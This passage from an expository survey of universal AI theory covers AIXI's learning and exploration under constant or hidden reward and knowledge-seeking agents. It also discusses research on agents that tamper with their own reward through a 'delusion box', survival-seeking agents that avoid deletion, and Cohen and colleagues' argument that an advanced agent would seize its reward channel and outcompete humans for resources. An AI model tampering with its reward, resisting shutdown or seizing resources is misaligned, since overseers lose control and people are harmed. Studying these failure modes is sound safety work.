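All of this assumes that the true environment has positive prior weight. A hypothesis with a prior of 0 stays at 0 whatever the agent sees. In the room with the switch and the lamp, the robot's two hypotheses are that a press lights the lamp with probability 0.9 or 0.5. Suppose the true probability is 0.7. Each press then adds on average 0.1 bits of evidence for 0.5 over 0.9, because 0.5 is closer to 0.7 in divergence, and the robot becomes practically certain of a false hypothesis. Its predictions stay wrong by 0.12 bits per press, or about 119 bits after 1,000 presses. If one of its hypotheses had been true, the theorem would have limited the total to 1 bit.

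A wider class reduces this risk but can't remove it. For any given learner, Leike describes a sequence whose next symbol is always the one the learner gave the lower probability. The learner's error rate never falls below one half, although the sequence is deterministic. If the learner is computable, so is the sequence. Leike and Hutter use this to prove that Solomonoff's mixture, which learns every computable sequence, is not computable.

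A Bayesian mixture can still predict well when the true environment is outside its class. If a coin's bias is an incomputable number, no hypothesis in Solomonoff's class matches it exactly, but some come arbitrarily close. Leike shows that the fraction of steps on which the mixture predicts inaccurately then goes to zero, although its beliefs about the infinite future never fully merge with the truth.

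### Environments that look the same

Even when the class contains the true environment, the theorem guarantees good predictions but not that the agent will identify that environment. Hutter says plainly that identification is not the aim. Suppose environments A and A′ give every percept the same probability, whatever the agent does. If each starts with a weight of one quarter and a third environment, B, with one half, then data from A drive the weight of B towards 0 and those of A and A′ towards one half each. The weight of A only doubles, so the agent gains 1 of the 2 bits it would need to become certain of A. To gain the other bit, it would have to tell A from A′, but no percept can change the ratio of their weights from its prior value.

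Removing an informative reward can create such pairs, as with A and C in the three-environment example. This can also happen when the agent has a choice of actions. Suppose a robot faces two doors. In environment L, opening the left door brings a reward of 1 and opening the right door brings 0. In environment R, the rewards are swapped. The camera shows the same empty corridor behind both doors. If the robot receives its rewards, it learns which environment it is in when it opens the first door, which uses up the whole budget of 1 bit.

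If the reward channel is disconnected or fixed at 0, every percept has the same probability in L and R whichever door the robot opens, so the weights stay at one half no matter how many times it opens a door. The corridor is always empty, so the robot's predictions are perfect from the first step. The theorem therefore holds even though the robot never learns whether it is in L or R.

Research on monitored Markov decision processes studies this situation for agents that should still maximise a reward they cannot always see. A monitor either shows the agent the reward or reports it as unobservable. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) puts environments in the same class if they differ only in rewards the agent can never observe, since the agent cannot tell them apart. In the terms of *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025),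 a problem is solvable if some policy is optimal for every reward function the agent cannot rule out. The two doors without a reward channel are unsolvable, because the optimal choices in L and R are opposite. The same paper calls a problem "hopeless" if every policy is optimal for some reward function that remains possible. A problem in which the agent can never see any reward is hopeless, because the possible reward functions include a constant one, for which every policy is optimal.

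In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent can switch a monitor on and off with a button. While the monitor is on, the agent sees its rewards but receives a penalty. If we add such a button to the room with the two doors, the robot can distinguish L from R, but only by pressing the button.

### Actions the agent does not take

The error bound is an average over the histories that the agent's own policy produces. The guarantee is therefore on-policy, meaning it covers only the consequences of actions the agent takes, and off-policy predictions about other actions can be wrong. A robot that always waits beside the switch correctly predicts a dark lamp at every step, but its beliefs about what pressing the switch would do can stay wrong for ever without violating the theorem.

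Leike's theorem on the value of the agent's own policy guarantees even less when the reward is a known constant, because the agent's estimate of that value is correct before it has observed anything. Whatever the agent then learns changes its predictions of observations, not its estimates of value.

On-policy convergence also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions about an action the agent has tried but no longer takes. The hypothesis class can contain environments that change, for example one in which the switch does nothing until step 1,000 and works from then on. A robot that pressed the switch ten times in the first hundred steps and then stopped has no evidence about how it works later.

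The gap closes if the agent keeps trying every action. Leike observes that with enough exploration all actions become on-policy, because the agent sometimes takes each of them. The error bound then depends on how often it does so. If the robot presses the switch with a probability of at least 1% at every step, the expected error of its predictions about pressing, added up over all steps whether it presses or not, is at most 100 times the original bound. With two equally likely hypotheses, the limit is 100 bits instead of 1, which is still finite, so these predictions also converge. At a probability of 0.1% the limit is 1,000 bits, and at zero there is no limit. This calculation covers only single actions. To learn where a sequence of ten unusual actions leads, the agent has to carry out the whole sequence repeatedly. Agents built to seek knowledge explore in this way by design, but a reward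 maximiser whose reward is constant may have no reason to.

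## How an agent acts when its reward is constant

A reward maximiser explores when it expects exploring to increase its reward. Under a known constant reward c, it expects the same total reward from every option. If the interaction never ends, any policy yields c now, γc at the next step, γ²c at the one after, and so on, for a total of c/(1 − γ). (This sum leaves out the factor 1 − γ that scales values to between 0 and 1.) For example, at γ = 0.9 and c = 0.5, pressing the switch for ever, waiting for ever, and alternating between them in any way all have a value of 5.

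### Ties decide which data arrive

The agent must still choose an action. When two actions tie, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) allows an arbitrary choice between them, because the choice doesn't affect the agent's value. The choice can still greatly affect what the agent learns.

In the room with the switch and the lamp, the reward is always 0, so every action is optimal, and robots with the same prior and update rule can learn different amounts depending on how they break ties. A robot that always takes the first tied action on a fixed list learns nothing about the switch if the list begins with "wait". If the list begins with "press" and A is the true environment, each press adds on average 0.53 bits of evidence for A, and after 20 steps the odds for A are typically about 1,500 to 1. A robot that tosses a coin at each step presses about ten times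 in those 20 steps and reaches odds of about 40 to 1.

A designer could also tell the robot to choose, among tied actions, the one with the highest expected information gain. It would then explore while still maximising reward. The definition of AIXI neither requires nor forbids this rule.

### What information is worth

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of a Bayesian decision maker. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the proof. The agent can choose an act now, or first see the result e of a free experiment and then choose. Choosing now earns the expected utility U of the act that is best on average. Waiting lets the agent pick the best act for each result, and an average of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the averages:

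Σ Pr(e) · maxₐ E[U(a) | e] ≥ maxₐ Σ Pr(e) · E[U(a) | e].

Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 if it correctly names its environment. If it guesses blindly, its expected reward is 0.5. If it presses the switch once first, the lamp lights with probability 0.7. When the lamp lights, the robot names A and is right with probability 0.64. Otherwise it names B and is right with probability 0.83. Overall it is right 70% of the time, so the press raises its expected reward by 0.2. Now suppose the robot receives 1 whatever it names. The press changes its probabilities for A and B as before, but both sides of the inequality equal 1, so the press does not raise its expected reward.

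According to Skyrms, information has zero value only if the agent is already certain of the result or if the same act is best whatever the result. A known constant reward meets the second condition for every experiment, because all acts are equally good after any result.

Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson both anticipated Good's result. Skyrms describes two manuscript pages from the 1920s in which Ramsey plotted the expected utility of the best act against the probability of an uncertain proposition. The curve lies below any straight line drawn between two of its points, and the gap between line and curve is the value of learning more. Under a constant reward the curve is a horizontal line, so there is no gap. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, draws attention to Hosiasson's early version of the result, published in 1931.

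An agent that knows its reward is constant would therefore not give up any reward to see more, but it has no reason to look away either. While the camera is on, the agent updates on what it shows. If the agent happens to choose one of the equally rewarded actions that switches the camera off, those updates stop.

Good's theorem has known exceptions, in which an agent may prefer not to receive free information. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the theorem's assumptions, including that acts do not change the probabilities of the states their outcomes depend on. Skyrms shows that the theorem fails for agents that treat their own choices as evidence. Such an agent may refuse a free look into a closed box because it expects to then make a choice that is bad news about the contents. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem also fails for agents with imprecise probabilities.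 These exceptions disappear when the reward is known to be constant, because all outcomes are then equally good and information can neither help nor harm the agent.

### Beliefs that behaviour does not reveal

An indifferent agent's choices also don't reveal its beliefs. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which supplied the decision theory for Good's proof, derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences among bets. If the agent would rather win a prize when the lamp lights than win the same prize when a coin lands heads, it considers the lamp more likely than heads. This method works only if the agent wants the prize, so one of Savage's axioms requires the agent to prefer at least one outcome to another. An agent that knows its reward is constant has no such preference.

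Suppose one robot has watched the lamp for hours and gives A a probability of 0.99, while another has just arrived and gives it 0.5. If they break ties in the same way, they act identically from now on, so no one could infer their probabilities from their choices. But if each were offered the chance to give up 0.8 of reward in exchange for a reward of 1 if the environment is A, only the experienced robot would accept. Aimless behaviour is therefore poor evidence that an agent has stopped learning.

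### Why AIXI is almost never indifferent

AIXI can observe only that its reward has been constant so far, so it still gives weight to environments in which the reward later changes, and these can favour one action over another. For any history and any next action, Leike and Hutter construct an environment that reproduces the history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes that action and 0 forever if it does not. Another such environment rewards a different action, and the two would cancel only if their weights were equal. After a million identical rewards, AIXI will therefore normally still prefer one action, perhaps by less than a billionth. Because it has unlimited precision, it takes the preferred action however small the difference is.

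Exact ties are possible, though, for some choices of universal computer. Leike and Hutter describe one that produces the "indifference prior". Every program for it starts with a string of m bits, which the computer uses to scramble the agent's first m actions before passing them on. All strings of this length are equally likely, so under the mixture the first m percepts do not depend on what the agent does. If the agent cares only about those m steps, every policy is optimal. The agent is indifferent because it expects its actions to have no influence, even though the rewards may vary widely and it still updates on them. Leike and Hutter call this choice of computer unnatural because its shortest program is longer than m bits. The result also no longer holds if the agent's lifetime grows while the computer stays the same.

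The agent does not collect much better data when its actions nearly tie in value than when they tie exactly. It breaks an exact tie by the order in which the actions are listed. In a near-tie, its choice depends on unlikely hypotheses, whose weights depend on the choice of computer.

### A run of zeros and a run of ones

An agent whose reward has been constant so far acts differently depending on how high that reward is. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9, and the agent has chosen "left" many times, always receiving the same reward, but has never tried "right".

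If left has always given a reward of 0 and the agent expects this to continue, staying with left is worth 0. Suppose the agent assigns a 1% probability to right always giving 1, and otherwise expects right to give 0. If right does always give 1, it is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 at a discount factor of 0.9, so trying it is worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. The agent therefore tries right at once, because 0.1 is more than 0. It would do so even at a probability of one in a million, because a failed attempt loses no reward. An agent receiving the lowest possible reward thus keeps testing alternatives as long as it assigns some probability to getting more from them.

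If left has always given a reward of 1 and the agent expects this to continue, staying is worth 10, and no option can be worth more. Suppose the agent assigns 99% probability to right also giving 1, and 1% to it giving 0. Trying right once would then lower the expected reward by 0.01 and could gain nothing. The agent therefore never tries right, and the 1% stays at 1% however long the agent runs.

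Between the extremes, the outcome depends on the agent's patience. If left pays a constant c, and right pays 1 for ever with probability p and otherwise 0, a single attempt is worthwhile when

c < p / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

With p at 1%, the agent tries right if left's reward is below 0.09 at γ = 0.9, below 0.50 at γ = 0.99, and below 0.91 at γ = 0.999. If left's reward is 1, the agent doesn't try right, however close γ is to 1.

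Even at the maximum reward, the agent still learns from everything it observes while choosing left, as on-policy convergence requires. Its beliefs about right can also change if some of its hypotheses connect the two options, for example if a dim light on the left would mean that right is broken. And if the agent thinks that left might stop giving this reward one day, knowing about right is of some use. But it can usually wait to test right until left fails, so it has a reason to test it earlier only if the opportunity may disappear.

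### When exploration stops for good

The freeze at the maximum reward doesn't reduce the agent's reward, because the agent is already getting the most it can. The failure is more serious when something better exists and the agent never finds it. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that in some computable environments, AIXI fails to approach the best achievable value, even on average over time.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) reuses the argument for an agent whose only aim is to survive. The agent's utility is 1 while its program is intact and 0 otherwise. In the example, action 1 is harmless, but action 0 makes the environment delete the program for one step and then restore it. Once the agent is confident of this, it never takes action 0 again, and its utility is a constant 1. If action 0 later becomes harmless and leads to something the agent could use, the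 agent will not find out.

The dogmatic prior produces the same effect without any bad experience. Under this prior, the agent expects a reward of 0 for ever if it leaves some arbitrary policy. Leike and Hutter build the prior by adding one environment to an ordinary universal mixture. This environment copies the mixture's predictions while the agent follows the policy and gives a reward of 0 for ever after the first departure. They assign this environment a weight of ½ and scale the original mixture to ε/2. At ε = 0.01, the added environment holds about 99% of the total weight. No percept can change that share while the agent follows the policy, because the added environment and the original mixture make the same predictions. The expected value of departing is then at most about 1% of the maximum. The agent therefore keeps to the policy as long as the policy's expected value under the original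 mixture is more than 1% of the maximum.

Under such a prior, a constant reward of 0.5 or even 0.02 can keep the agent following the policy for ever. A constant reward of 0 can lead it to depart from the policy. As the reward it expects from the policy falls towards zero, the small remaining chance that a departure goes well becomes worth more. Leike and Hutter note that the agent then has little to lose, as in the example with left and right.

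This prior barely harms prediction. At ε = 0.01, it adds less than 8 bits to the limit on the agent's lifetime errors, which the agent can overcome. But its effect on the agent's actions can be permanent. Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to discounting, which makes the agent start collecting reward before it has explored enough to correct its prior. They mention that one class of environments avoids the problem, ergodic Markov decision processes, where the agent can always return to any state. In these environments, a Bayes-optimal agent that looks further and further ahead approaches the best achievable value.

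Another remedy is Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which adds exploratory phases to a Bayesian agent. The agent's average shortfall from the best achievable value then goes to zero in every environment in AIXI's class, whatever the choice of computer. To achieve this, the agent takes actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Leike and Hutter also doubt that a vanishing average shortfall is a good standard of optimality, because an agent can meet it by walking into a trap where the reward is always 0 and every policy is therefore optimal.

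### The delusion box

An agent may also make its own reward constant. Ring and Orseau study agents that can tamper with their own inputs. They divide the environment into an inner environment and a "delusion box", and all outputs of the inner environment pass through the box before reaching the agent. Part of each action is a program for the box. At first the box leaves everything unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace any input with another.

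A reward maximiser programs the box to deliver a reward of 1 at every step. Ring and Orseau work out how sure it has to be that the box exists. Let P be that probability and r̄ the reward the agent expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P, since it pays 1 if the box is real. Not using it is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), on the generous assumption that the agent would receive the maximum reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

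P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

If the agent expects a reward of 0.5 without the box, the threshold is two thirds. It rises to 0.91 if the agent expects 0.9 and falls to one half if it expects 0, so an agent that expects less reward without the box needs less certainty before it cheats. The agent may switch at a lower certainty than these thresholds, because the calculation assumes the worst about using the box and the best about leaving it alone.

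Ring and Orseau compare this behaviour with human drug use, but note that the reward maximiser "does not lose its capacity to reason or to receive information from the world." It has to replace only the reward and can leave the rest of the percept unchanged. Two of their other agents have to replace their real observations. A goal-seeking agent, whose utility depends on observing that it has reached its goal, feeds itself the observations that mark success. A prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point for each input it predicts correctly, replaces its inputs with a sequence it can predict. Their knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box because it would learn little from a program it wrote itself.

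The reward maximiser can therefore keep learning, but it gains no reward by doing so. If it is certain that the box will always give a reward of 1, a box program that passes on the camera image has the same value as one that blanks it out. Whether the agent keeps seeing the world once again depends on how it breaks ties. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) later treated the delusion box as a case of reward tampering in which the agent corrupts the input to its reward function rather than the function itself.

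The agent's actions are no longer tied in value if it can lose its constant reward. Ring and Orseau next let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. In a special case, the only alternative to the agent's own program is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. The optimal agent then receives a reward of 1 exactly when its program is intact, so it behaves like an agent whose only goal is survival. Such an agent needs the camera to see threats coming, and it will explore as far as it safely can. This result is exact for an agent that already knows its environment, and Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same way.

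### When the interaction can end

The sum c/(1 − γ) holds only if rewards keep arriving. If an action can end the interaction, a constant reward no longer makes all policies equal, and the sign of c determines which are better. Universal agents face this possibility because some programs in their mixtures never produce another output, so the probabilities of all possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die, meaning that it will receive no more percepts and take no more actions.

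Martin and colleagues prove that, for an agent that maximises value, death in this sense is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is 0 for ever. The zero doesn't have to be programmed in, because once percepts stop arriving there are no more rewards to add up. An agent that knows its environment and whose rewards are never negative will therefore avoid an action that means certain death, and one whose rewards are all negative will choose such an action if it can. At γ = 0.9, living for ever on a constant reward of 0.1 has a value of 1, and living for ever on −0.1 has a value of −1, while death has a value of 0 in both cases. A constant reward of 0 leaves the agent indifferent between living and dying. Martin and colleagues exclude that case by assuming that some available action always has a value other than zero.

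In reinforcement learning, adding the same amount to every reward normally doesn't change how an agent should behave. But here, shifting the rewards from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0 changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use the reward range as a tripwire, so that an agent would shut itself down if it reached a dangerous level of intelligence.

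Information also regains value if the agent can die. Suppose the agent must go through one of two doors that it can't tell apart. One is fatal, and the other leads to a constant reward of 1 forever. A blind choice is worth 5 on average. If the agent can look first for free, it takes the safe door and gets 10, so the look is worth 5. If the constant reward is −1, a blind choice is worth −5 on average. Looking first lets the agent choose the fatal door, which is worth 0, so the look is again worth 5. If the constant reward is 0, the look is worth nothing because both doors are worth 0.

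AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, but it can learn only while it is alive. Martin and colleagues compare the true environment, if it is risky, with a safe version that behaves the same way except that the agent never dies. Every percept the agent lives to receive is at least as probable in the safe version, so the weight of the true environment relative to the safe version can only fall or stay the same. If the true risk of death is 1% at each step, surviving 1,000 steps cuts that relative weight to less than 1/20,000 of its initial value. The agent applies Bayes' rule correctly but shifts its belief from the true environment toward the safe version, because it can never observe its own death, which would be the evidence against the safe version.

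AIXI's estimate of the risk along its actual path therefore goes to zero, whatever the real risk is. Martin and colleagues write that AIXI learns "that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal." It can still believe that the actions it avoids are dangerous, since it never tests them.

### Agents that intervene in their reward

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already found a way to tamper with its inputs. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would look for one. Cohen and Hutter explain the idea in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. In their example, a "magic box" displays a number measuring how good the state of the world is, and a camera reads the number and passes it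 to the agent as its reward. The agent's past rewards fit both the hypothesis that the reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that it is whatever number the camera reads.

The best plan depends on which of the two hypotheses is true, so by Good's theorem the agent expects to gain from finding out, provided the test gives up little reward. The agent can put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. It then receives the number on the paper as its reward, which refutes the box hypothesis. From then on it tries to maximise the number the camera sees.

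The easiest way for the agent to keep its reward at the maximum is to hold a sheet of paper showing a 1 in front of the camera for ever. The agent would then have nothing to gain or lose if it knew that its reward would always be 1, but its reward has only been constant so far, and somebody might take the sheet away. Cohen, in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, expects the agent to spend vast resources on protecting the sheet. According to the summary of the research paper's conclusion in the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food. An agent with a constant maximum reward can therefore still act and learn a great deal, as long as some of its hypotheses predict a loss.

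Cohen defends each of the argument's six assumptions. The agent generates hypotheses at least as well as a human. It rationally weighs what it would gain and lose by learning. It has no strong bias against the camera hypothesis. It loses little by testing the hypotheses against each other. If no theoretical argument rules out a feat, an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve it. Finally, a sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in any winnable game.

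Cohen grants exceptions to several of these assumptions. For an agent that has only ever seen chessboards, the hypothesis that the world is a chessboard and winning is rewarded is far simpler than the hypothesis that a computer simulates chess and a memory cell records the result. Such an agent might never take the equivalent of the camera hypothesis seriously. An agent with a short horizon may decide the test isn't worthwhile, because it sacrifices one step out of ten instead of one out of a million. But Cohen expects developers will want agents that plan far ahead in the real world. Even with deliberately optimistic estimates, Cohen gives only a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent built by developers who ignore the argument would violate at least one assumption.

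Critics have also questioned a more basic assumption, that an agent trained with rewards tries to obtain reward at all. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out what produces reward in each new game and then pursue it. This shows that some tasks require an agent to model its reward, but not that the agent will value reward above everything else. A commenter on Cohen's essay illustrates the difference with a monk, who may correctly predict that narcotics would feel better than any meditation and still refuse them because taking them would change what the monk cares about.

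AIXI cannot refuse as the monk does, because it maximises reward by definition. Researchers disagree about whether trained systems will come to resemble it. AIXI Labs, a research organisation that studies AI safety through variants of AIXI, believes that reinforcement learners with long horizons converge towards some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful, though it concedes that the claim needs more rigour. One respondent to its announcement accepts that theorists could define a sequence of agents that converges to AIXI, but sees little reason to expect this of systems trained by popular methods. The respondent argues that developers use reward to signal the behaviour they want, and have settled on pretraining followed by short episodes of reinforcement learning with a fairly secure reward channel because this conveys the signal reasonably well. The argument of Cohen and colleagues is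 therefore much stronger as an account of what AIXI would do than as a forecast about AI systems in general.

Cohen's essay also considers an agent that knows it has stopped seeing its reward. The agent maximises the reward it would get if rewards still arrived. In the magic box example, no percept can now distinguish the two hypotheses, so their relative weights stay fixed and the agent has no reason to run the test with the paper. Instead, it maximises the weighted average of the rewards under the two hypotheses. Suppose each hypothesis has a weight of one half and the box shows 0.2. Holding a 1 in front of the camera then gives an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 per step. If the agent also improves the world until the box shows 0.9, the average rises to 0.95.

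A hidden reward therefore affects behaviour differently from a constant one. The agent's options still differ in value, and learning how the world works is still useful because it helps the agent raise the number on the box. The only evidence it can't get is evidence about the reward itself. Cohen sees this as the main drawback of the design, because the agent has less flexibility to refine its understanding of its goal.

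## Agents built to seek knowledge or to value observations

An agent can use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs without a reward, but it needs something to maximise when it chooses its actions. Some researchers have given it a utility function that scores its history or the environment in which that history occurred, while others have made learning the goal.

### Scoring the whole history

In 2012, writers on the forum LessWrong discussed how to remove AIXI's dependence on its reward channel. One of them, Anja, replaced the sum of rewards with a single utility for the entire sequence of actions and observations. Mennen (2012), in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, considers this only a small improvement, because the utility still depends on what the agent can see. If the robot in the room with the switch and the lamp got one point for every image of a lit lamp, it could score as well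 by hanging a photograph of one in front of its camera as by pressing the switch.

Mennen's alternative applies the utility function to the agent's actions and a program that might be generating the world. For every program that fits the observations so far, the agent works out what would happen and how good it would be, then averages the results using the usual weights. The agent now gains nothing from the photograph, because the lamp in the program is still dark. However, somebody has to write a utility function that can find the lamp inside an arbitrary program.

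Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter developed the general theory of utilities on histories in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Their agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility under AIXI's mixture, and the utility function may assign a number to any history, finite or infinite. Without rewards, a percept is just an observation, and the agent updates on it exactly as it would under a known constant reward. The difference lies in the choice of actions. Policies can now differ in value, so information about what they lead to can be worth having. (A utility function that gave every history the same score would bring the old indifference back.)

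An optimal policy is guaranteed to exist if the utility function is continuous. Continuity means that the range of final utilities still possible after n steps of a history shrinks to a single value as n grows. Discounted reward meets this condition. At γ = 0.9, the steps after the 44th carry less than 1% of the total weight.

The agent that gets 1 − 1/t for first taking a certain action at step t, and nothing if it never does, violates the condition. However long it has waited, its final utility could still be 0 or close to 1, so the range of possible utilities never narrows. Discounting would fix this. If the payoff at step t were also multiplied by 0.9ᵗ, the agent would do best to act at step 4. Mennen had already imposed a similar condition and suggested avoiding the need for it by choosing a tiny ε and following any policy whose expected utility is within ε of the upper limit.

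Wyeth and Hutter also had to decide how to value a history that stops, since some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing output. In their example, one action is safe and gives a reward of 1, while another gives 2 but ends the interaction half the time. Rewards at successive steps are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1, and always taking the risk is worth 2/3 if an interaction that ends brings no more reward. But the agent can instead treat what comes next as unknown and assume the worst reward it considers possible, because a hypothesis that stops making predictions need not mean death. If that worst reward is 1, as it is here, the risky policy is worth 4/3 and becomes the better choice. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the probability missing from the mixture's predictions tends to match a real chance of death.

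### Rewards the agent never perceives

An agent that values the lamp itself may care about things it cannot observe. Kosoy, in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, gives the example of Alice in Dominica, who donates money to prevent malaria in Africa and usually never sees the result, though in principle she could find out. Kosoy also constructs a case in which two hypotheses assign different rewards to states that look identical, and a different action is best under each. No observation favours either hypothesis, so the agent never learns which action is best, even though none of its actions is irreversible.

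The robot that faces two doors and has a disconnected reward channel is in this position. Suppose it still values the reward, which is 1 behind the left door in environment L and 1 behind the right door in environment R. It could replace the hidden reward with the reward it currently expects, which is 0.5 behind either door. No percept can change the weights of L and R, so the expected reward stays at 0.5, and the robot now has a known, constant reward in place of one it couldn't perceive.

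Kosoy points out that this replacement preserves the expected utility of every policy but not the agent's regret, which is how much less reward it collects than an agent that knew the true environment from the start. With the hidden reward, the informed agent collects 1 at every step and the robot averages 0.5, so the robot's regret grows without bound. After the replacement, both collect 0.5 at every step, so the regret is zero even though the robot knows no more about its environment than before.

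Kosoy's remedy is to require the same reward for any two states that no policy could tell apart, meaning that they give the same probabilities of observations under every policy. The reward function must also be continuous, and must assign a random mixture of states the average of their rewards. Kosoy proves that for every such function, some experiment is certain to end and gives an unbiased estimate of the reward at the moment the experiment began.

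The experiment may lower the agent's reward. In Kosoy's illustration, an agent makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers. It can open a shutter to look, but doing so makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the metal's shape. The agent should therefore look occasionally while it learns what the levers do, and keep the shutter closed most of the time. It can learn how to obtain its reward despite long periods without observing it. Kosoy proves a regret bound for a simpler setting without traps, in which the agent sees the state but doesn't know how much reward it gives. An example is a robot that must sort gold and silver balls by weight before it knows which metal is heavier.

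### Agents that seek knowledge

Laurent Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) introduced an agent whose goal is to learn. Orseau places it halfway between Solomonoff induction, which only predicts, and AIXI, which needs a teacher to supply its rewards. The knowledge-seeking agent needs no teacher and aims to explore its world completely.

Orseau's early agents seek percepts to which their own mixture ξ assigns low probability. The Shannon agent scores −log₂ ξ(e) for a percept e, and the Square agent scores −ξ(e). *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) introduced the KL agent, which maximises expected information gain, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

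A choice between two coins shows how these agents differ. At each step the agent flips either a coin it knows to be fair or a mystery coin, whose probability of heads is either 0.9 or 0.5. The agent initially gives each possibility a weight of one half, so its mixture assigns the mystery coin a 0.7 probability of heads. The table shows the score each agent expects from the first flip.

| Agent | Fair coin | Mystery coin | Choice |
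|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 1.00 | 0.88 | fair |
| Square | −0.50 | −0.58 | fair |
| KL | 0 | 0.15 | mystery |

The Shannon agent's expected score is the entropy of the next percept, which is the sum of the expected information gain and the noise that would remain if the agent knew the true environment. This is 0.15 + 0.73 = 0.88 bits for the mystery coin and 0 + 1 = 1 bit for the fair coin. The Shannon agent values both parts equally, so it prefers the fair coin, even though it learns nothing from it. The KL agent counts only the information gain, so it prefers the mystery coin.

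The Shannon agent keeps flipping the fair coin forever, because heads and tails each score exactly 1 bit and no flip of either coin can have a higher expected score. This choice makes its utility constant and leaves its beliefs about the mystery coin at one half each. The KL agent keeps flipping the mystery coin. Its gains shrink as it becomes surer of the bias, and on average they add up to no more than the 1 bit of uncertainty it started with.

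If every hypothesis is deterministic, there is no noise, so the Shannon agent's expected score equals the information gain. This is why the early design worked in the setting Orseau proposed it for. Leike and Hutter note that in deterministic computable environments, the Shannon and KL agents both eventually do as well as the best policy could, each by its own measure. They add that the KL agent also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take, which the general on-policy guarantee for Bayesian agents does not cover.

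Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent made little use of the delusion box because it had little to learn from inputs it had programmed itself. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau says more generally that "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment". He suspects, but is not sure, that no other non-trivial utility function has this property. In a noisy world, the argument holds better for the KL agent than for the Shannon agent. A Shannon agent could easily build a machine that flips fair coins and keep gaining utility from its output, even if it knew exactly how the machine worked.

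Programs that stop can mislead the Shannon agent even without noise of this kind. Leike and Hutter describe two equally likely environments and two actions, α and β. After α, the interaction ends with probability 0.9. Otherwise the agent receives a 0 in one environment and a 1 in the other. After β, the interaction ends with probability 0.5 and otherwise the agent receives a 0 in both environments, so it can tell the environments apart only by taking α.

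The mixture gives each of the two percepts after α a probability of 0.05, and it gives the single percept after β a probability of 0.5. These probabilities add up to less than 1, which makes the mixture a semimeasure instead of an ordinary probability distribution. If the agent nevertheless applies the entropy formula directly, it gets

α: −2 × 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 = 0.432

β: −0.5 × log₂ 0.5 = 0.5

and chooses β, from which it can learn nothing. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 solves the problem. The two percepts after α then have probability one half each, for an entropy of 1 bit, and the percept after β is certain, for an entropy of 0.

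### Adding information-seeking to reward-seeking

Tor Lattimore's BayesExp combines a pure knowledge-seeker, which ignores reward, with a pure reward-seeker, which may stop exploring too soon. As Leike and Hutter describe it, the agent compares the most information it can expect to gain with a threshold ε, which falls towards zero over time. If the expected gain is above the threshold, the agent follows the most informative policy until all later rewards carry only a fraction ε of the total weight. This takes 44 steps at γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. If the gain is not above the threshold, the agent takes one step as an ordinary reward maximiser and checks again.

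A BayesExp agent explores whenever it expects to learn enough, even if its reward has never varied or it knows that its reward is constant. Thompson sampling also adds exploration, but that exploration depends on reward. The agent draws an environment at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. If the reward is a known constant, every policy is optimal in whichever environment the agent draws, so its exploration depends on how it breaks ties.

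BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that its average shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero. This guarantee holds for geometric discounting but fails if the agent's horizon grows as fast as its age. Even when the guarantee holds, the agent's reward may occasionally be poor for a while, because the agent commits to whole phases of exploration. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the shortfall itself to go to zero with probability 1. Lattimore and Hutter had already shown that no deterministic policy can achieve this in all computable environments.

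A randomised policy can. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, define an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length m, each of which is the m-step plan with the highest expected information gain. At each step it may begin one, continue one that it could have begun earlier, or take the action with the highest expected reward. The probability of taking a given expedition's next step is

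min { 1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain },

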